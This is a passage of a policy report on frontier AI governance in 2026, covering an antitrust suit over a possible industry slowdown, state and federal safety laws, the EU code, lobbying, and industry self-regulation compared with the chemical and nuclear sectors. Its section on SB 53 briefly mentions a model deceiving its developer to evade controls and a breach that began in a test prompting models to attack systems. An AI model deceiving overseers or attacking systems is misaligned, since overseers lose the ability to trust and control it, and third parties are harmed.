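Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, so subscribers will get less for their money than competition would have given them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

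The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for rules or an exemption. They object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The engineers' society lost its 1978 case on a similar principle.

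Proving an agreement will be harder for the plaintiffs. The complaint relies on public statements: the essay, the supportive replies that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis posted the same day, and the July statement by laboratory staff. A public invitation followed by public acceptances can amount to an agreement. But none of the replies named a speed, a date or a model to hold back, and each executive could have had their own reasons to want more caution. The White House accord, which all four companies signed less than two weeks later, set no limit on speed either. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a slowdown happened and made their subscriptions worth less.

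The case was still in its early stages in November. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a federal judge in California had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants in what appears to be this lawsuit. The decision did not settle whether the companies had agreed to anything.

Trump's signature on the White House accord would not protect the companies from antitrust liability if they used their regular meetings to agree on a slowdown. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their efforts to support prices. The Supreme Court said that such approval gives no immunity unless Congress has authorised it.

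Conditional promises also carry some legal risk. A company may decide on its own to delay a model unless a rival goes ahead, as several safety frameworks provide. But if an executive publicly offered to slow down provided that named competitors did too, the FTC could treat the offer as an invitation to collude, even if nobody accepted. It did so in 2006, after the chief executive of Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, told investors on what terms the company would end a price war.

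### Obstacle or excuse

In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined proposals for cooperation between AI developers, mainly under European law, and found tensions with competition law that careful design could often reduce. One proposal came from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence, and to start helping it. Competition authorities look first for promises between leading companies to stop competing.

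Most lawyers who commented in 2026 thought that existing law leaves developers a lot of room to cooperate. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that developers could do more together than the dispute over a waiver suggested. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber quoted seven respondents anonymously, and only one was open to an exemption. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

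The companies' conduct also suggests that competition law rarely prevents modest cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared warnings since March of that year, all without a waiver from competition law. A developer that refused to share a dangerous vulnerability and blamed competition law would be hard to believe.

It could also ask the Justice Department in advance for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. These letters can take months, but in 2020 the department promised answers within seven days for projects to fight the pandemic. Companies that register a joint research project with the government can limit private damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. Neither route gives full protection, since a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs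 and registration doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. Companies also have less guidance than before, because the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on a replacement in 2026.

The objection is much stronger for an agreement on speed. Gan's model suggests that a laboratory slowing down alone would achieve far less than a common rule. Competition law allows a company to slow down alone, but companies that agree to slow down together risk triple damages. Judges have no good way to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against slower progress in chatbots. The quick lawsuit shows that even discussing a common pace in public can be expensive.

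An exemption would solve this, but companies that could lawfully discuss how fast to develop AI would also find it easier to discuss prices or which customers to leave to each other. Smaller developers would have to trust them not to. The exemption could require a government official to attend the meetings, publish the minutes and let outsiders object. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence in antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Federal officials used it for medical supplies during the pandemic. But companies can use it only when the administration wants the agreement, and this administration didn't want a slowdown.

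Legislation would avoid most of the problem, because a company that obeys a legal speed limit hasn't agreed to anything with its competitors. Amodei moved in this direction in November, when he proposed a law with both speed limits and rules for pacing the frontier. Such a law could still favour the companies that lobbied for it. Competition law would give Cohere no remedy if it did, so Gomez would have to make his case to Congress before the law passed.

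## How company practice enters law and formal standards

Legislators who regulate frontier AI tend to start from what the leading developers already do. In the findings of SB 53, the first American law on the subject, California's legislature acknowledged that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but added that not all of them reported enough (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, two years after Anthropic published the first framework.

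### What California made compulsory

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of them must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy $1 billion of property, in one incident.

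| Duty | What leading developers did before | What SB 53 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Most had one, as they had promised in Seoul | The company must follow it, and must justify any material change within 30 days |
| Summarise risk tests when releasing a model | Common, but with gaps and delays | The summary must appear by the day of release |
| Assess risks from using models inside the company | Uncommon | A confidential summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
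| Report critical safety incidents | No regular reports to a government | A report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could die or be seriously hurt |
| Use outside evaluators | Some did | The company must describe its approach, but need not hire anyone |

The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Fines stop at $1 million per violation.

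The incident duty goes furthest beyond earlier practice, but it is narrow. It mostly covers events that involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in 2026 may well have fallen outside the definition, because it began in an internal test that prompted models to attack systems, and nobody was hurt.

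SB 53 doesn't require a company to withhold a dangerous model, although sixteen companies had promised to do so in Seoul. If a company includes that promise in its framework, it becomes enforceable because the law requires the company to follow the framework. This gives companies a reason to put less in the framework. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which thezvi interprets as a sign that it is willing to prepare one document for the law and another "for real". A more charitable explanation is that a company can be more ambitious in a voluntary policy when missing a goal doesn't break the law.

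Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, arguing that without the law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their voluntary disclosures. This is a good argument, and Anthropic also had little to change because it already did most of what the law required. OpenAI didn't endorse the bill. It asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or made a testing agreement with the federal government. The legislature partly agreed, allowing the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. Meta called the finished law a positive step. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz complained that separate state rules would hurt start-ups.

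A year earlier OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it. Developers' support for the later law therefore reflects what the legislature had taken out as much as a change in their views.

### A threshold that many Claude models don't reach

SB 53's main duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If his count included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the law's does, California did not require Anthropic to publish risk assessments for most of its new models or to report incidents involving them. Anthropic publishes assessments anyway, but a less careful company with equally efficient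 methods could stop doing so.

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed for pretraining as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10^25 operations, too few for the law to cover it. Training on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations and bring the model under the law, although the two models would probably have similar abilities.

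The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so its rule would cover both of these models. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Kaplan's statement is a strong reason to lower the threshold or add a test of ability. Lowering the threshold alone would also cover more small developers, although the revenue test would still exempt them from the heaviest duties.

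### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said at the time that the company had taken no position on the bill, but he worried that it was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies.

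Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed replacing the whole text. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators strengthened her version before she signed the act in December 2025, on the understanding that they would amend it to follow California's wording. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

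The final version of New York's RAISE Act does not ban the release of dangerous models, and its maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million. It also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier versions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result while asking for a federal law. The final version is arguably broader in one respect, because it drops a cost requirement. MultiState notes that the original covered only models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

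New York kept two provisions that California lacks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An office with its own staff and rulemaking power may matter more than the clauses the developers got removed, but the developers will lobby it too.

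### Who shaped the European code

In Europe, companies had an official part in writing the rules. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting of the code of practice. They included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments worked in four groups covering transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The participants commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the chairs then wrote the final code, published in July 2025.

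Companies that provide general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, and the German group LobbyControl criticised this in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025). They argued that developers could discuss their objections at length, while civil society groups had to put short questions into an online tool and hope other participants voted for those questions.

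The Commission justified the workshops with providers by saying that they were the main companies that would have to follow the code. Providers also took part in the general sessions, and the AI Office promised to give all participants minutes of the workshops. The chairs did need to know whether a developer could carry out a proposed test. But civil society groups relying on minutes would learn what a company had said only after the workshop. Inviting one or two critics to each workshop would have let them challenge companies' claims that something was impossible or too expensive.

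The best-known change came in the third draft, which moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider. Reporters Without Borders left the process that month, complaining that the text did nothing to protect reliable information. The final code requires special attention to four risks, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Three of the four were already central to developers' own frameworks.

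Company influence could explain this, but so could the chairs' own views and the wording of the AI Act. Several of the chairs had worried about extreme risks for years, and the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most powerful models, which fits biological weapons better than discrimination. The code also influenced the companies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code appeared.

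### Standards that carry legal weight

Under the AI Act, companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can use another method but must then prove that it is good enough. The committee members who write the standard can therefore decide in practice what a vague phrase in the law, such as "appropriate" accuracy, means for a product.

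Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, writes Europe's AI standards. Its international counterpart, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has written AI standards since 2017. In both committees, national standards bodies vote rather than companies, and they send experts whose employers usually pay for their time. This favours large companies, because the work takes years and a charity may have nobody to spare. European consumer groups and trade unions can send representatives to JTC 21, but they can't vote.

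Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias Baked In* (2025) identified 143 members of JTC 21, largely from public sources such as LinkedIn profiles. Of these, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four people each, Google at least three and Amazon two.

These figures better support a complaint about business in general than one about frontier developers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon together supplied about nine of the 143, or 6%. The count may have missed experts who don't advertise their membership, and it might understate corporate influence, since a consultant or professor may work for a developer without mentioning it. It also can't show who drafted a clause or whose amendments were accepted.

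SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies are certified to it. An auditor checks whether the company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but the company largely decides which risks it accepts. The Commission's researchers found that existing international standards focused too much on an organisation's aims and too little on the people its products affect. JTC 21 therefore had to write a European standard for quality management instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001.

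The European standards are badly late. The Commission wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026. The measures include skipping a final vote on drafts that had already won approval and letting small groups of active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. This saves time but gives outsiders one less chance to object. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone the duties that depend on the standards, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Frontier developers are less affected, because their own duties under the Act have applied since August 2025 and the code already covers them.

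### Rival campaign funds

American developers have also tried to influence who gets elected. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and supports candidates who favour a single national framework for AI. The first candidate it announced it would oppose was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, whose founders wanted to elect candidates from both parties who support AI safeguards.

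Anthropic was more committed to this contest than OpenAI. It donated as a company, whereas OpenAI's president, Brockman, gave his own money. Brockman also backed out of a further $25 million donation in September 2026, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. By then OpenAI was publicly asking for stricter oversight, which made his earlier donations awkward.

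Leading the Future lost most of its risky bets in November. Its Republican arm spent more than $2 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost with 46.5% of the vote, and more than $500,000 on each of two House candidates who also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

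That verdict is too strong. The network put most of its money into candidates who were already likely to win, and dozens did. The Republicans it backed who lost were running in a terrible year for their party. The Straits Times' *US midterms* lists Elon Musk, who owns a frontier developer, as the biggest single donor, at over $445 million, and he also gained little from his spending. An NBC exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) is a better sign of voters' opinion. More than half of respondents said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

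Campaign money may matter more for how it influences legislators before an election than for how it changes the result. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told *Wired* that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" legislators into leaving AI safety alone. If that worked, the main effect would be that some bills were never introduced, which can't be measured by counting which candidates won.

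### What developers want from Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and by early December three serious bills on frontier AI were under consideration. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Anthropic had circulated its own draft in the autumn, which Politico obtained in October.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
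|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government | The government, which must approve each release | The Commerce Secretary |
| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones |

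California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, to define the risks that a company must study. Anthropic's draft bill uses the same figures to define the harm that must be foreseeable and imminent before the government can stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that no other federal agency could suspend a model under the draft. Anthropic had reason to want that limit, because the Trump administration had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

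The draft would also have overridden parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that in exchange it included frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports to the Commerce Department. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the exchange by saying that some members of Congress would not pass a safety law that left states entirely free. thezvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was nowhere near strong enough to justify the exchange. Cimino promised to revise the wording. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

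The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The version Trahan summarized in November would replace only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it.

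The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would go furthest. Federal officials could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. "No industry gets to police itself", Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

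The latest texts were only days old in early December, so the developers' positions mostly have to be inferred from their earlier requests. Amodei wants evaluators inside companies and a legal speed limit, which brings Anthropic closest to the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic could still disagree with the draft over liability, because Amodei wants companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, while the draft would make them liable for unintended actions their models take against others.

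All three bills go beyond OpenAI's June blueprint, in which the evaluator could not block a model. They also go beyond Google's proposal for voluntary audits, at least as it stood in June. Meta has the most to object to, since Mark Zuckerberg opposed any policy that delayed American releases by even a month, and the MONITOR Act would make every release wait for approval.

Developers and safety groups agree most about disclosure and outside audits, as Representative Sam Liccardo observed in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. They disagree about who writes the standard auditors apply. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to give that job to the government, "not AI companies". The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal standard, so it would not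 meet the coalition's demand.

### Governments, business users and Chinese companies

Other governments have reasons not to leave the rules to American companies or to Washington. At a G7 lunch in June 2026, Amodei and Hassabis called for a U.S.-led coalition that would set standards and exclude China. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition* (2026) points out that a few days earlier the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to cut off international access to its newest models. A government that depended on those models would easily see the risk of letting one country control both the standards and access to the models.

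On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan reported. The next day, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards. In November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human control of AI, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. These efforts give more countries a say, but so far none includes the power to inspect a model or punish a developer.

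Large companies that use AI also formed a council in November 2026. Unlike most governments, these companies can buy from a competing developer. If enough of them demanded the same audit, a developer would have to take the demand seriously even without a law. But their interests are narrower than the public's, because buyers worry mostly about harm to themselves.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with a research institute under China's industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and be more open about risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found in 2025 that much of this resembled what Western companies had promised in Seoul, but with less emphasis on thresholds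 beyond which a company would stop.

Chinese developers had less room to write their own rules. Since 2023 they have had to register public chatbots and similar services with the authorities, who also check whether the output is politically acceptable. The voluntary commitments cover some dangers that those rules were not designed for. A US-led standards coalition without China would leave out the companies that make the most capable open-weight models, which people in member countries could still download.

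## Whether companies keep the norms they agree to

Only a few of the promises AI companies have made since 2023 have become law. For the rest, outsiders have to work out whether a company kept its promise, usually from documents the company chose to publish.

### The White House pledges

Seven companies signed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments in July 2023, followed by eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises: to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-made images and sound, report publicly on what their models could do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

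The text of the companies' promises was three pages long and gave nobody the job of checking whether the companies kept them. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release another model as powerful as GPT-4 without the promises applying to it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used the wording of the pledge to split its eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 363, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the pledge, such as "protecting children".

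The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which sellers would do anyway. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-made content, but half the companies got full marks on this item because they made no image or audio models. Those marks were worth 4 of the 30 points, as many as Apple earned in total.

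No company showed that it had helped citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17% if Palantir gets no marks and 23% if it gets full marks; the paper scores it both ways.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they can understate or overstate what companies did. A company that guards its model weights well has a reason not to describe how, and only one of the eight promises was about public reporting. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, since a company earned the same credit for something it would have done anyway.

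A low score is still informative because most companies could have raised theirs by publishing a little more. Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each one, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same.

The researchers did the grading themselves. They acknowledge a Stanford fellowship but no company funding. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, was also involved in the EU code of practice, but they describe that work as entirely unrelated to the study.

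### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index was broader. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades, and no company scored above a C+.

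The weakest area was existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a D+, and six companies failed. The reviewers found that no company had run controlled trials to test whether the graded models helped people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using its model widely before outsiders finished testing it.

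The institute's grades partly reflect its opinions about what companies should do. Its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. The institute chose the graders, and one of them, Sneha Revanur, leads a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Companies earn marks on one indicator for answering the institute's survey and on another for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company that kept every promise could still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute.

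### How many companies kept the Seoul promise

The promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework is easier to check. By METR's latest count, 12 of the 20 signatories have done so. METR listed 11 in March 2025, a month after the deadline, including a draft from xAI. Nvidia, which signed late, is the only addition since. The deadline evidently worked on companies that meant to comply, several of which published in the last few days before it, but it had little effect on the others.

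A company that has published a framework may not yet have put it into practice. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic and Meta had put most of their policies into practice, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on theirs.

| Company | In the Frontier Model Forum | White House pledges, to December 2024 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Seoul framework |
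|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | 2.28 | Published |
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | 2.66 | Published |
| Google | Yes | 77% | 2.01 | Published |
| Microsoft | Yes | 73% | Not graded | Published |
| Amazon | Yes | 67% | Not graded | Published |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | 1.32 | Published |
| Nvidia | No | 50% | Not graded | Published |
| Apple | No | 13% | Not graded | Did not sign |
| Zhipu | No | Did not sign | 0.88 | Not published |
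| Alibaba | No | Did not sign | 0.87 | Did not sign |
| xAI | No | Did not sign | 0.65 | Published |
| DeepSeek | No | Did not sign | 0.47 | Did not sign |
| Mistral | No | Did not sign | 0.33 | Not published |

Both sets of grades rank the same three companies highest, with Meta some way behind. This agreement is weaker evidence for the ranking than it may seem, because both sets rely heavily on what companies publish.

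### Late reports and a disputed breach

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a report on its safety tests. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. It told TechCrunch that this release was experimental. Google published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April.

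That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outsiders had tested the model. Neither pledge stated how soon a report had to appear, so it is hard to prove a breach. But calling a model "experimental" does not reduce the harm it can do, and the public had no safety report when it began using this one.

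xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a safety report about six weeks later, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised it in public. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It just hadn't published the results. xAI had also promised to finish its draft safety framework by May, and did so in August.

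In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model, and that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by not applying them. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods, which OpenAI judged it couldn't. OpenAI had written the rule itself, and it also interpreted the rule and ran the tests used to decide whether it applied.

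In none of these replies did the company blame a competitor. The best evidence of competitive pressure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. People familiar with the tests attributed this to competition, while OpenAI attributed it to more efficient, automated testing. For Google and xAI, critics have inferred the pressure from how quickly the companies release models. It is a plausible inference, but a company may also publish late because it is disorganised or because nobody penalises it. (The competitor clauses in safety frameworks are better evidence that developers expect rivalry to affect their safeguards.)

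### What happened in the chemical industry

Older industries have a longer record of keeping or breaking voluntary rules. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. American manufacturers responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Their trade association required its roughly 180 members to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but did not specify by how much, and each company assessed its own progress.

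*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies from 1990 to 1996, using emissions data that plants had to report to the government. Members improved no faster than non-members, and more slowly in some of the statistical models. The companies that joined were larger and better known, as one would expect if they had more reputation to protect. They also polluted more than others in the same line of business.

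The whole industry cut its emissions, weighted by toxicity, by nearly half. A member could therefore truthfully advertise a large improvement that the programme did not cause. AI companies could likewise advertise safety improvements that their joint norms did not cause, which is why a comparison with non-members matters.

King and Lenox were cautious about the finding that members did worse, because it disappeared in a model that allowed for fixed differences between companies, and because members might have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies. They were more confident that the programme hadn't helped. By then the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

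Companies that chose to join might also have faced harder problems from the start. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Their method relies on the fact that a company joins on behalf of all its plants. If strict local rules in New Jersey force a company to clean up its plant there, joining becomes cheaper, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The New Jersey rules don't directly change what the Louisiana plant emits, so any difference in that plant's emissions is more likely to come from membership.

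They found no benefit either. In some versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and plant size, was 7% to 9% higher than it would otherwise have been, which would cancel more than a year of the industry's average progress.

Terry Yosie of the trade association defended the programme in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He pointed out that the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Neither study covers the reformed programme, so the two are evidence against self-assessment without penalties rather than against all self-regulation.

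### Why the nuclear operators' institute worked better

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They too feared that one company's accident would ruin them all, but they gave their institute far more power than the chemical companies gave theirs.

INPO grades each plant after an inspection by a team that includes staff from other operators. The operators' chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, where those with bad results have to explain themselves. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO can take a persistent problem to a company's board and, as a last step, suspend the company's membership. INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, more than 35 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025.

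Two outside organisations give operators reason to care about their grades. Most operators share an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sees INPO's reports and charges less for better plants. An operator that left INPO would risk losing its insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can shut a plant down. If INPO finds a violation of federal rules that the operator hasn't reported, it must make sure the NRC knows.

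In the 1980s, INPO and the NRC both put pressure on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, including operators asleep on duty, and were dissatisfied with the company's response. The NRC ordered the plant to close. When the company proposed a plan to reopen it, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

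| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Each company assesses itself | Inspectors from INPO and other operators visit every plant | Mostly self-assessment; some outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Penalties | Expulsion possible but unused by 2000 | Pressure from other chief executives, then suspension | None published by an industry body |
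| Insurance | Not part of the programme | A shared insurer sets premiums using INPO's reports | No shared insurer |
| Regulator behind the scheme | None enforced the codes | The NRC can close a plant | The EU can fine developers; the US has no licensing agency for AI |

The AI industry is only partly monitored and partly regulated. Auditors under the White House accord may add monitoring after their December deadline, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Illinois's SB 315 includes independent audits. The US government suspended Anthropic's best models in June using export controls, which were unrelated to whether Anthropic had kept a joint promise.

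INPO keeps its grades secret from the public, but this does little harm because the insurer and rival executives see the grades and can act on them. This complicates the usual demand for more disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum also keeps its members' warnings private, but it has no comparable insurer.

AI developers would also find INPO harder to copy because they compete more directly. When the utilities founded it, regulation limited competition between them, so a company could admit a fault to the others without losing customers to them. If OpenAI admitted a fault in a similar group, it could be telling a direct competitor such as Google.

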